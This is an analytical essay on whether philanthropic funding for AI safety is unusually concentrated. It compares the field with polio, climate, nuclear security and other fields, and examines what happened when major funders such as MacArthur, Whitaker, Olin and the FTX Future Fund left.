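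These reports describe where the money goes more fully than who gives it, so they can't be used to calculate a top share or an HHI. The totals are still large enough to rule out a dominant funder with some confidence. Half of the foundation money would be more than $3B a year, while the Gates Foundation's largest programme area in 2025, which includes polio and immunisation, received $2.2B. To provide half of the low estimate for all donors, a single funder would need to give nearly $5.9B, or 69% of the Gates Foundation's total spending that year.

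Climate philanthropy almost certainly comes from a much larger group of funders than AI safety funding does. ClimateWorks' *Climate Giving Surges 20% in 2023, Outpaces Growth in Global Philanthropy* (2024) drew on data from individuals and more than 90 foundations for the previous year's estimate. Some funders' shares may still be large, since a single foundation could give 20% or 30% of the total.

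Recipients are more unevenly spread. Menon and Dooley (2026) report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* that over 70% of the foundation money meant for a single country or region goes to the United States and Europe. A grant to a solar project in Kenya and one to a lobbying group in Brussels may come from the same donor, so the HHI can't be inferred from where the money goes.

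Narrow parts of climate philanthropy could easily have a dominant funder even though the whole doesn't. Clean electricity, the best-funded sector, received $840M from foundations in 2024, while food and agriculture in Africa received nearly $80M, up from $30M the year before. A donor giving just over $40M a year could supply more than half of the African total while accounting for less than 1% of foundation giving on climate. One large foundation could also have supplied the entire increase of roughly $50M.

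Funding may well be highly concentrated for research on reflecting sunlight back into space, which might cool the planet without removing any carbon dioxide. The field is small and controversial, and companies have little reason to pay for it. But no sound figure for the largest funder's share is available to confirm this.

Climate philanthropy covers farming, transport, power stations and much else, so AI safety is more like one of its sectors than the whole field. A fairer comparison would take a climate sector with about $500M of philanthropic money and count its donors.

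### Size, age and controversy

Funding isn't highly concentrated in every small field. Polio and AI safety each receive about $600M from philanthropy, and their largest funders give 85% and 72% of it, respectively. Farmed animal advocacy receives less than half as much, but its largest funder gives only about 25% under the broad definition. One possible reason is that large animal charities can raise money from the public, while few AI safety groups do.

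A field's size mainly limits how large a share one funder can provide. Funding half of the farmed animal field would take about $130M a year, which dozens of foundations and billionaires could afford, but hardly anyone could afford to fund half of climate philanthropy. If AI safety funding grew to $10B a year, Coefficient would have to give five times what it is expected to give in 2026 to remain dominant.

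Fields don't reliably attract more large donors as they age. The Gates Foundation gave 3% of the polio campaign's money when the campaign was nearly twenty years old, and 57% when it was thirty-four. Bloomberg has worked on tobacco for two decades, and the Buffett foundation is over sixty years old. Coefficient has funded AI safety for about ten years, and the polio figures give no reason to assume its share will fall just because the field matures.

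Some concentration comes from how donors choose causes. In his 2006 pledge, Buffett wrote that he and his wife had created their foundation for important problems with "very limited funding constituencies", and that he hoped it would focus on one or two of them. A billionaire who follows that rule will often become the dominant funder within a few grants, because hardly anyone else gives to those causes. Coefficient similarly argues that AI safety receives too little money relative to the risks. One funder's large share may therefore reflect a deliberate search for neglected problems rather than a donor driving others away.

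Controversy can discourage other donors, which may help explain why abortion rights and tobacco control depend on a few rich people. It can't be the main explanation everywhere, because polio and neglected-disease research have the highest measured shares in the table, and few donors would be embarrassed to support either.

Its effect on the main funder's public role is clearer. The Buffett foundation avoids publicity, while Bloomberg and Coefficient attract hostile articles about foreign or Silicon Valley money. In AI policy, Coefficient argues that conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy from recognisably European ones. It also says that some conservative groups may be a poor fit for Good Ventures. A British animal charity or a think tank in Brussels might therefore value a second funder even if Coefficient offered to pay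 for everything. Polio vaccinators also face distrust in some countries, but that distrust has little to do with which foundation gives the money.

### A biased list of fields

The table can't show how common dominant funders are, because most of its fields were chosen because they have one. Suppose philanthropy supports 200 fields of roughly AI safety's size, and one funder gives over 70% of the money in ten of them. Someone who asks experts to name fields with a famous main funder will hear about those ten. AI safety, at 72%, will look ordinary or even diverse beside them, although it is more concentrated than 95% of the 200.

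Uneven attention to large funders makes this worse. Journalists write about a donor who seems to control a controversial cause, and fundraisers warn about dependence when they want new donors. Neither group has much reason to write about a field with forty medium-sized foundations. A field with a dominant but discreet donor can go unnoticed too, so the list probably misses some concentrated fields as well as many dispersed ones.

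Some fields are also more likely to have good data. The Gates Foundation pays for G-FINDER, and GPEI publishes its donors' contributions because it runs a large international programme. The two best-measured comparisons therefore both have the Gates Foundation as their main funder, and they overlap in purpose. Counting them as independent examples would exaggerate the evidence that the largest funder's share in philanthropic fields tends to be above 80%.

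Including climate change doesn't correct the bias, because it was also chosen deliberately, as a large field with many donors. The table shows a range by combining fields known for one funder with one known for many, but the average across those fields is meaningless.

A better test would start with a list of causes compiled for another purpose, such as the categories in a grants database. Researchers would keep those that receive, say, $300M to $1B of philanthropic money a year, pick twenty at random, and only then look up the funders. They would use the same year and treat intermediaries the same way for every field. They would also keep fields with poor data, since dropping fields like abortion rights would bias the sample again. Even twenty fields would give only a rough ranking. AI safety could fairly be called unusual if it had a higher top share than nineteen of them, but a position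 near the middle would be hard to distinguish from chance.

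## What happened when a main funder left

A field's top share is the fraction of its money that one funder's decision could remove. If the largest funder gives a share *s* of the total and then leaves, the remaining funders must give 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much as before to restore the total. That is 1.5 times as much if the lost funder gave a third of the money, and four times as much if it gave three-quarters. On the latest shares, the other philanthropists would have to give 3.6 times as much as now in AI safety and six times as much in neglected-disease research.

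The damage also depends on how much warning recipients get, how much they have saved and whether anyone else steps in. A charity with savings equal to six months' spending can carry on at full size for 20 months without new money if the departing funder provided 30% of its income, but for less than nine months if the funder provided 70%.

### Nuclear security loses the MacArthur Foundation

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, set up a formal programme on international peace and security in 1984. It paid think tanks, university centres and campaign groups to study nuclear policy, train specialists and keep up unofficial talks between rival countries. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its nuclear security grants at $460M over three decades, plus $100M between 2015 and 2020.

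Estimates of MacArthur's share of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues vary a lot. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put it at 32%, or about $15M of the roughly $47M a year that private funders gave, based on a database kept by the donors' network Toma led. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which was one of MacArthur's largest grantees, cited the foundation's own estimate of around 45%. *Consolidation and Redesign*, by Global Zero, a group that campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, put the share at more than half.

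Part of the disagreement is about how much MacArthur gave. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts it at around $20M a year since 2015. With $20M instead of $15M, and the other donors' $32M unchanged, MacArthur's share rises to 38%. Global Zero could be right only if MacArthur gave more than $32M a year, which none of these accounts supports, or if the group meant a narrower field. MacArthur was therefore probably the largest funder but not a dominant one. On Toma's figures, the other donors would have had to increase their giving by about half to replace MacArthur's.

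The MacArthur Foundation had made nuclear risk one of its four "Big Bets", large programmes with a time limit. This one aimed to end the production and stockpiling of material for nuclear weapons. According to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets*, an outside assessment found no clear path to the programme's medium- and long-term goals in the time available. In late 2020 MacArthur decided to leave the field, and it told its grantees by email in February 2021. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said he wasn't sure that anybody he knew in the field had expected it.

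Some grantees thought MacArthur had set the wrong test. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association pointed out that experts and policymakers had been working on weapons material since the 1960s, so it could be unrealistic to expect a transformation in five to ten years. Rohlfing suggested instead that nobody senior remained to argue for the work, because MacArthur had a new president and the head of its nuclear programme had left in 2020. Her organisation lost money through the decision, but the timing is consistent with her explanation. If she was right, forty years of funding had come to depend on a few people inside one foundation, a dependence that the top share does not measure.

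MacArthur softened its exit with about $30M of final grants over three years. That is $10M a year, so its funding immediately fell by a third or a half, depending on which figure for its earlier giving is correct. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) accounts for nearly $26M of the money:

| Purpose | Grants | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
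| Flexible support for core organisations | $12.8M | 10 |
| Bringing in new people and organisations | $5.5M | 13 |
| Research questioning the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3M | 5 |
| Security risks of nuclear power as a climate solution | $3.1M | 5 |

Half of this money went to new people and new lines of work just as the field's largest funder was leaving. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

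Nearly half of the ten core organisations found some replacement money, but the evaluation doesn't give the amounts. Most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before. MacArthur commissioned the evaluation, but the findings are unflattering, including the judgement that the foundation left at a sensitive moment. The interviews ended in July 2024, too early to show which organisations would survive.

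Grantees' own statements also need some care, because grantees naturally stress the danger when appealing to donors and may play it down in interviews. Tierney wrote to supporters with "considerable urgency" about the decision and said his centre had been one of the larger beneficiaries. He later told Inside Philanthropy that the centre was very stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the exit disruptive but was grateful for three years' warning.

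Global Zero did worse, suspending operations at the end of 2023. It cited a year of financial uncertainty and did not mention MacArthur. It had begun planning a reorganisation in 2020, before MacArthur's announcement, and later merged with another campaign group, Beyond the Bomb, partly to attract new donors. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* lists Global Zero among the last 14 recipients, which shared just over $6M. MacArthur's exit probably contributed to the suspension, but Global Zero had already complained of shrinking funds across the field, so it might have suspended operations anyway.

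Toma expected a gap of only about $5M a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10M a year to nuclear security. But in April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) reported that support for policy research and training had dwindled. Carnegie, by then the field's largest private funder, joined Longview and others to offer up to $10.2M. Its own contribution of up to $4M covers two years. If the rest is also spread over two years, the consortium will provide up to $5.1M a year, about a third of the $15M a year that MacArthur used to give. Some of that may not be new money, since Carnegie and Longview already supported nuclear work.

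The new money also pays for different things. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced $8.2M for 20 organisations, and eight of the grants came from the consortium's call for proposals. The announcement lists $275,000 for modelling nuclear escalation in orbit and $600,000 for a study of whether inspectors could verify compliance with the Outer Space Treaty. MacArthur's core grantees had particularly valued money they could spend on anything, including salaries and rent. The field's funding could therefore return to its old total while some of its existing organisations still struggled to pay their staff.

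### Two foundations that planned to close

Biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medicine, such as by designing artificial joints, lost a much larger funder with less apparent damage. U.A. Whitaker, an American industrialist, left $60M to the Whitaker Foundation when he died in 1975, and his wife, Helen, left it another $37M in 1982. According to Duke University's *Whitaker Foundation and Helen F. Whitaker Fund (1975–2006)*, Whitaker asked the foundation to spend everything within 40 years but didn't require it. In 1991 the foundation's governing committee decided to close it in 2006, and then raised spending to about $70M a year. The foundation gave away about $800M in total, most of it for biomedical engineering.

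Much of the money helped universities establish biomedical engineering departments. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed Into Existence* counts 22 departments in the early 1990s and 80 in a later year. Sources disagree on how many of these the Whitaker Foundation created. Duke credits it with more than 75, which is almost certainly too many, because only about 75 existed when it closed and some were older than the foundation. The Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* gives a more believable figure of 30.

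Universities also put in their own money. When Whitaker gave the University of Pennsylvania $14M for bioengineering, the university added $42.8M, according to Penn Today's *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants*. The university was paying about three-quarters of the cost before the foundation left. Pennsylvania had an unusually old and strong programme, so other universities may have contributed less. But any department with students and permanent professors can draw on tuition fees and other research grants, and its university can't easily close it when one donor leaves.

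The departments survived, but individual researchers had less protection. The Washington Examiner reported fears that the closure would leave scientists without support. *Weaned, via Whitaker*, in The Scientist, reported that 31 biomedical researchers received Whitaker grants in 2005, the foundation's last full year. Its first advice to people in that position was to plan ahead. Whitaker had given research grants to about 1,500 early-career academics, and after it closed, the next generation had one fewer funder to apply to.

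The John M. Olin Foundation left a similar legacy in law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Olin, another industrialist, wanted his foundation to spend everything within a generation, and it closed in 2005. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics* puts its support for the field at more than $68M, starting with a $100,000 grant in 1974. The Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* gives a slightly higher total, with about $50M for work within law schools and $20M for individual research and special programmes.

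The foundation warned its recipients well in advance. An account published by Philanthropy Roundtable about four years before the end gave 2005 as the closing date and put the foundation's spending at about $20M a year across all its interests, roughly a fifth of its assets. The foundation then made large parting gifts. Stanford received $3M, bringing its total to $8.2M, according to Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*. Harvard received $10M in 2003, which The Harvard Crimson's *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift* called the largest foundation grant in the law school's history.

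Steven Shavell, who directed the Harvard centre, told the Crimson that he hoped to make the money last "a good many years." If the centre invested the $10M and spent 5% a year, it would have about $500,000 a year indefinitely, which could support a good part of a small academic centre. Harvard Law School (2003) described the Harvard centre as supporting more than 20 research fellows a year and writing a textbook that other law schools could adopt. Stanford's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics* still describes itself as active, with seminars, working papers and student fellowships.

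Fortune (2008) quoted the economist Robert Litan, who believed that law and economics had lost momentum and funding after Olin closed. He also thought the work had become too mathematical and too narrow, a problem that more money might not have solved. Universities kept the centres going, but that doesn't show that they replaced everything Olin had paid for.

Replacing a funder with an endowment would cost far more in AI safety. An endowment providing the same 5% a year would need about $8.2B to replace the $409M that Coefficient gave in 2025. Even replacing MacArthur's $15M a year would have required $300M, ten times what the foundation spent on leaving.

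### Funders that stopped suddenly

AI safety has lost one large funder without warning. The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. According to Fortune (2022), it planned to give at least $100M and perhaps $1B in its first year. By September it reported $160M in awards, though EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the total at around $100M, possibly from an earlier count. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff announced they had resigned.

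Neither total shows how much AI safety lost. The fund also gave to other causes, including $10M to HelixNano, a startup working on a Covid vaccine, and it had already paid some of the grants. If a quarter of the $160M was for AI safety, that would be $40M, half of what McAleese counted from the three main AI safety funds for 2023. The larger loss may have been the money that people expected in later years, but a plan to spend "possibly" $1B is too vague to estimate that loss.

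The collapse threatened money that recipients already had as well as money they were waiting for. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarising a Reuters report, described researchers at leading universities who never received promised funds and others who tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to. Another Bankman-Fried charity paused its remaining payments to the news organisation ProPublica, which had expected them in April 2023 and April 2024. Recipients of multi-year grants normally have some warning before their funding ends, but not if the donor runs out of money.

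Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), AI safety's largest funder, helped some of those affected when the smaller Future Fund failed. It recorded $753,162 in grants to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, and it funded some organisations separately. No other funder in the field would be large enough to do the same for Coefficient's grantees if Coefficient left.

The Future Fund had also made AI safety look less dependent on Open Philanthropy, because a large second funder lowers the top share and usually the HHI. Neither measure reflects how secure a funder's money is. A foundation with a diversified endowment counts the same as one whose money is all in a failing company if both grant the same amount that year.

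Recorded funding for research on vaccines and diagnostic tests for the eye infection trachoma fell to zero by 2023, after the European Commission and then the NIH stopped funding it. There was no scandal or large withdrawal. Funding had averaged $2.6M a year over the decade before 2021, according to Impact Global Health. The formula for replacing a funder doesn't work here because *s* is 100% when the last funder leaves, so no remaining funder can give more and a new one has to start.

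The lost $2.6M was about 0.06% of all spending on neglected-disease research in 2023, so a lack of money in the wider field can't explain why nobody replaced it. The Gates Foundation or several governments could easily have done so, but they may have judged that the research was unpromising or that existing treatments were good enough. The survey may also have missed a small grant, as it did with yaws.

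Aid for treating and controlling neglected tropical diseases is much larger and has several main donors. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported in a statement carried by allAfrica (2026) that a small number of donors gave nearly 80% of international aid for these diseases between 2018 and 2024. Sudden cuts then disrupted mass treatment, patient care, disease surveillance and the control of insects that spread infection. Total resources remain 30% below their pre-pandemic level.

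The 80% combines several donors, so it isn't comparable with Coefficient's 72%. If five donors gave 16% each, the top share would be 16% and the five would add only 0.13 to the HHI. But a field can lose most of its money if its donors cut back together, as governments facing the same budget pressures might.

The loss can also exceed the money withdrawn. WHO warned that funding cuts put donated medicines at risk of expiring. A drug company may donate pills worth far more than it costs to distribute them, but if the funder paying for distribution leaves and nobody replaces it, the pills are wasted.

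Progress against these diseases has continued. By June 2026, 63 countries had eliminated at least one of them, up from 42 at the end of 2020, and the number of people needing treatment fell by 19% between 2020 and 2024. But these achievements depended on years of earlier spending, so they are weak evidence of what the cuts will do.

### Warning, replacement money and lasting institutions

| Funding that ended or fell | Warning | Replacement money | What remained |
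|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur, nuclear security | About three years | Some, mostly for projects | Mixed: some core groups found money, Global Zero suspended operations |
| Whitaker, biomedical engineering | 15 years | Universities shared the cost before the exit | University departments |
| Olin, law and economics | At least four years | Parting gifts, but disputed beyond those | Law school centres |
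| FTX Future Fund, AI safety and other causes | None | Small career grants and some support for organisations | The fund itself closed |
| European Commission and NIH, trachoma research | None on record | None by 2023 | No recorded research |
| Several donors, neglected tropical diseases | Little, where cuts were abrupt | Not enough to restore earlier levels | National programmes, with disrupted services |

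Warning clearly helps, but MacArthur's three years of notice weren't enough to secure the future of most of its core grantees. The main difference in the fields that fared well is that their money had gone to universities, which had other income and a reason to continue the work. Whitaker and Olin helped create jobs that universities would keep paying for. Many of MacArthur's grantees were independent organisations that had to raise next year's salaries from the same few foundations.

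The comparison makes planned closures look better than it should, for two reasons. First, Whitaker closed after deciding that it had achieved its main aim, whereas MacArthur left partly because it thought its goal was out of reach. A field was always likely to do better if its funder left after succeeding. Second, much of the history of Whitaker and Olin comes from Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors with good reason to collect success stories. It would be less likely to include a chapter on a foundation that spent its money on centres that later closed.

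AI safety has both kinds of recipient. Coefficient has funded university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose professors would keep their posts without its money. But Redwood Research, Epoch AI and MATS are independent nonprofits, so in this respect they are more like Global Zero than a department funded by Whitaker. If Coefficient stopped making new grants but honoured its existing ones, Redwood and Epoch, with grants of two and three years, would get roughly as much warning as MacArthur's grantees. If Coefficient ran out of money, they might get no warning.

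Nuclear security's other donors needed to increase their giving by about half to replace MacArthur, and they seem to have fallen well short. AI safety's other donors would have needed to increase theirs by 260% to replace Coefficient in 2025, or by 117% in 2026 on Manifund's forecast. AI has attracted far more public attention and private wealth than nuclear policy, so new donors might appear more readily, though critics of the AI companies might have to turn down some of their money.

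### The Gates Foundation's closing date and Good Ventures

In May 2025 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend about $200B over the next twenty years and close at the end of 2045. This gives neglected-disease research five years more warning than Whitaker gave biomedical engineering. It also gives governments, which already pay for most of the work, time to take over more of it. To replace the foundation's 2023 spending on this research, all other public and private funders would have to increase theirs by 23%. Other foundations acting alone would have to give six times as much as they did that year.

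The closing date doesn't guarantee that neglected-disease research will receive Gates money until 2045. The foundation could shift its spending to other health problems or to education long before then, and large trials, such as the one testing the tuberculosis vaccine M72, have their own end dates.

Good Ventures doesn't appear to have published a closing date or a spending timetable for AI safety. Moskovitz and Tuna have said they want to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes. Both are in their early forties, so that could mean another forty years of grants or a few years of very large ones. That goal also leaves them free to choose different causes. MacArthur still has its endowment but spends the money on other things, so even a firm promise to stay open until 2045 would not have helped its nuclear grantees.

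## What "unusually concentrated" can mean

The exits show why a large share matters, but a share can be large without being unusual. Calling AI safety funding "unusually concentrated" could mean that few other fields have a top share this high, that the money is more concentrated than unequal fortunes alone would make it, or that its HHI is above some fixed threshold. A field can be unusual in one of these senses and not in another. If every field had a top share of 70%, for example, AI safety would be ordinary, but its HHI would still exceed any reasonable threshold.

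### Rare among fields

No published study seems to have measured how concentrated funders are across many philanthropic fields. One of the closest, *Grant Distribution in Private Foundations*, uses the tax returns of 18,310 foundations from 2012 to 2016 to measure how each foundation divides its money among recipients. On that measure, a foundation that gives everything to one museum is completely concentrated, even if the museum has a thousand other donors.

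*Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) uses American tax forms to trace $208B of grants to universities and research institutions from 2010 to 2019. The top 200 funders, about 0.3% of all funders, gave 66% of the money. That is very unequal, but it isn't concentrated in the sense used here, because the 66% is spread across 200 funders. The Gates Foundation gave over $6.5B, or about 3% of the total. If no other funder gave more, the HHI can't be much above 0.03, so the effective number of funders is at least 30 or so.

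AI safety funding looks extraordinarily concentrated beside that, but the comparison is unfair because American science and higher education is such a broad field. The Gates Foundation's 3% share averaged $650M a year, more than all philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2025. A funder giving that much would dominate almost any field of AI safety's size.

A proper study of funding concentration across fields may soon be possible. American charities must give the tax authorities a confidential list, called Schedule B, of donors who gave them $5,000 or more in a year. Duquette, Kanter and Karol (2026) used these lists in *“B” is for “Big Gifts”* to produce what they call the first comprehensive map of large donors and the charities they support. Their data cover about half of all Schedule B filings in 2010 and nearly all of them in 2023.

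Researchers could use such a map to calculate the top share for each cause, but they would have to solve several problems first. Schedule B gives donors' names without taxpayer numbers, so one donor can appear under several spellings. Many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which they recommend grants, and these hide the original donor. Public universities don't file the form. The 26 areas of activity that charities choose from on their tax returns are too broad to identify AI safety or malaria research, so someone would have to sort the charities by hand.

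Nobody can yet say whether a top share of 72% is rare. Most of the fields compared here were already known for their main funder, so they can't show how common dominant funders are. They do show that AI safety isn't uniquely concentrated, since polio eradication and neglected-disease research both have higher top shares. Climate philanthropy almost certainly has a lower one.

Even a random sample of twenty fields could mislead. If 10% of fields had a top share above 72%, the sample would include none of them 12% of the time, and AI safety would wrongly appear more concentrated than any other field.

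### Higher than unequal fortunes would produce

Some concentration is inevitable because large fortunes are very unequal. If twenty billionaires each gave 1% of their wealth to a field, differences in wealth alone would explain why the richest gave the most.

A simple model shows how much concentration to expect. Rank the donors by size and suppose that donor number *k* gives in proportion to 1/*k*^*s*. If *s* is 0, all donors give the same. If *s* is 1, the second donor gives half as much as the first and the third gives a third as much. If *s* is 2, they give a quarter and a ninth. With *n* donors, the top share is

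1 ÷ (1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … + 1/*n*^*s*).

The table shows the results for 20 donors.

| *s* | Top share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 15% | 0.07 |
| 0.83 | 22% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.42 |
| 2.5 | 75% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.71 |

AI safety's 72% corresponds to an *s* of about 2.4, and the 83% for neglected-disease research to an *s* of 3.

Large fortunes are much less unequal than that. *The Forbes 400 and the Pareto wealth distribution* (2006) reports that the wealth of the 400 richest Americans followed a Pareto distribution from 1988 to 2003, with an average exponent of 1.49. At that exponent, doubling a wealth threshold divides the number of people above it by 2^1.49, or about 2.8. The model's *s* is one divided by the exponent, or about 0.67.

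*Wealth Inequality Among the Forbes 400 and U.S. Households Overall* (Nagayama, 2013) extended the series to 2012. From 1988 to 2012, *s* rose from 0.61 to 0.83 without the nine richest people, and from 0.59 to 0.78 with them. If twenty donors had fortunes distributed like these and all gave the same percentage of their wealth, the largest donor would give only 15% to 22% of the total.

The upper figure is probably too high for 2012, because the very richest people were poorer than the model predicts. Extending Nagayama's 2012 line to the top of the list gives a fortune of about $153B for the richest American, who had $56.7B (both in 2005 dollars), only 4.4 times as much as the 20th richest. In AI safety, Coefficient gave 68 times as much as Manifund, which ranked seventh.

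The Pareto distribution may not be the right one. Brzezinski (2013) found that when lists of the rich fit it, they usually fit alternatives such as the log-normal distribution as well. But the log-normal has fewer extreme fortunes, so it hardly helps the wealth explanation. A further rise in inequality since 2012 would hardly help either, since even an *s* of 1 gives a top share of 28%.

Donors' gifts to a field might be more unequal than their fortunes. In the data that Shekhtman and colleagues collected on science and higher education, an exponent *s* of about 1.1 reproduces the top 200 funders' share. With that exponent, the largest of 20 donors would give 31% of the total, less than half of Coefficient's share. But the right exponent may depend on the cause. *Collective Philanthropy* reports that gift sizes follow different patterns in different categories of charity, but a fairly constant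 pattern within each category.

### Luck, generosity and early arrival

The model describes a typical list of donors, but a real field's list may be atypical. If fortunes are drawn at random from a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the chance that the largest is at least *t* times the second largest is *t*^−α, however many are drawn. Coefficient gave 6.8 times as much as Longview. With Nagayama's exponents (1.20 to 1.71), the chance of a gap at least that large is between 4% and 10%. Unequal fortunes alone would therefore produce such a gap in only a few fields.

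This calculation treats each grantmaker as one donor, but Longview advises several. So the gap between the largest and second-largest individual donors to AI safety is probably wider than 6.8, and less likely to be due to luck.

Differences in generosity make the gap much easier to explain. With an *s* of 0.83, the largest fortune is 1.8 times the second largest. The richest donor would then give 6.8 times as much as the second richest if they devoted about four times as large a fraction of their wealth to the field. That is plausible, since most rich people give nothing to AI safety and Moskovitz and Tuna have made it one of their main causes.

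Data on the other AI safety funders support this explanation. Among the seven others with figures for 2025, Longview gave 38% of the money, and the model predicts 39% for the largest of seven donors when *s* is 1. Giving in the rest of the field therefore looks only slightly more unequal than wealth on a list of rich people, and one exceptionally committed donor produces most of the concentration. Neglected-disease research, by contrast, would still be highly concentrated without the Gates Foundation, because Wellcome gives 71% of the remaining philanthropic money.

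A field's age could also matter, because a new field has few donors. When *s* is 0.83, the top share is 64% with two donors, 51% with three, 44% with four and 32% with eight. So unequal fortunes alone would typically produce a dominant funder only in a field with three or fewer donors. A young field could easily have that few if one donor arrived early and the others had not yet noticed the field.

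Early donors tend to stay. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 69% of funding relationships continued the next year, and that those lasting seven years had a nearly 90% chance of continuing for another year. The typical amount given hardly changed over that time. If a field's first donor gives $60M a year and each year one new donor begins giving $10M annually, the first donor provides most of the funding for almost six years.

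Coefficient has kept its high share of AI safety funding by giving much more, not just by starting early. By its own count, its AI safety commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025. In polio, the Gates Foundation became the largest donor long after governments and Rotary had started.

For a field as large as climate philanthropy, with perhaps 90 donors, the model predicts that the largest donor provides 7% to 14% of the money. The actual share is unknown. A climate foundation that provided 25% would be far from dominant, but its share would still be higher than we would expect from unequal fortunes alone.

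The model also assumes that donors choose fields independently, which they don't. In the science data, two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times as likely to share another as two funders picked at random. If donors crowd into the same popular causes, a less popular field can end up with one large funder even when many rich people could support it.

### Above a fixed threshold

American competition authorities use HHI thresholds to decide which company mergers to examine closely. The thresholds are usually stated on the scale that runs to 10,000. They are convenient because they don't require a sample of other fields, but the authorities have changed them more than once.

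The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (2010) classed a market as moderately concentrated from 1,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and highly concentrated above 2,500. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 replacement, returned the threshold for high concentration to 1,800, its level from 1982 until 2010. On the scale from 0 to 1, the 2010 and 2023 thresholds for high concentration are 0.25 and 0.18, or effective numbers of 4.0 and 5.6 equal-sized firms.

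The lower threshold has stayed in place after a change of government. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the Trump-appointed chair of the Federal Trade Commission, kept the 2023 guidelines partly for stability. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats them as current in the third quarter of 2026.

AI safety philanthropy has an HHI of 0.54 and neglected-disease philanthropy has an HHI of 0.71, so both fields are highly concentrated under either version. The same is true of any field where one funder provides more than half the money, because that share alone adds more than 0.25 to the index. A share above about 42% is enough to pass 0.18. Climate philanthropy can't be classified because no HHI is available for it.

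The choice of guidelines does matter for neglected-disease research as a whole, including funding from governments and companies. Its HHI of 0.23 to 0.25 is highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines but only moderately concentrated under the 2010 guidelines.

High concentration alone doesn't break any rule. The authorities also look at how much a merger would raise the HHI. This increase is twice the product of the two firms' market shares. Under the 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut this presumption.

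The rule gives an odd result when applied to grantmakers. Manifund gave only 1.06% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025, but if it merged with Coefficient, the HHI would rise by 153 points (2 × 72.2 × 1.06). That merger would be presumed illegal, as would Coefficient's merger with any funder that gave more than about $4M.

### Why the thresholds don't suit gifts

The authorities worry about concentration mainly because it can raise prices. A company that raises its price loses some customers to rivals, and the threat of losing them keeps the price down. If the company buys one of those rivals, it keeps the profit from customers who switch to that rival, so a higher price can become worthwhile. Fewer firms can also find it easier to avoid undercutting each other.

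Funders are more like buyers than sellers, and the 2010 guidelines cover buyers too. One example in the guidelines is a merger between the only two buyers of a farm product. The merged company can pay farmers less, so farmers lose income and grow less of it. The authorities are much less concerned if suppliers have many other attractive places to sell.

Several parts of this reasoning don't apply to gifts. In the farming example, the merged company keeps the money it saves by paying less. A grantmaker might also push for low salaries or overheads, but it would usually spend the savings on other grants. The recipients who accept the low salaries are worse off, but the field's total funding doesn't fall.

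Losing a large funder also differs from losing a large seller. If a supermarket closes, its customers can spend their money at other shops, but if a foundation closes, its money may leave the field. The HHI falls whether small funders grow or the large funder shrinks. If Coefficient had given only $60M in 2025, the same as Longview, the HHI would have fallen from 0.54 to 0.21. This would be a great improvement by the authorities' usual standards, but AI safety would have lost 62% of its philanthropic money.

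Markets and philanthropy also differ in what draws new entrants. Competition authorities may worry less about a merger if high prices would quickly attract new sellers. Donors have no profit incentive to enter a field with one funder. A potential donor might join because the field seems neglected, or go elsewhere on the assumption that the existing foundation is already funding it adequately.

Some of the reasoning does apply to philanthropy. A recipient with only one realistic funder has little bargaining power, like a farmer with only one buyer. The authorities recognise that market power can reduce variety and innovation as well as change prices, and a foundation could also reduce variety and innovation by rejecting ideas it doesn't like. The authorities also take concentration more seriously when market shares stay stable. By that test, the Gates Foundation's lead is the more firmly established,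 since its share of neglected-disease philanthropy stayed between 76% and 84% for eleven years.

But the authorities based their thresholds on experience with companies, and we can't infer from it the HHI at which concentrated funding begins to harm a field that depends on donations. AI safety is certainly above both thresholds, but this is weak evidence of a problem.

### Separate donors with linked wealth

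All of these tests assume that funders counted separately are independent, but their money could come from similar sources. Nagayama's data show how closely technology fortunes can follow the stock market. The average wealth of the 400 richest Americans rose fastest during the technology bubble of the late 1990s and fell most sharply after it. The share of the list whose fortunes came from technology businesses also grew, from 7.3% in 1982 to 25.5% in 2011.

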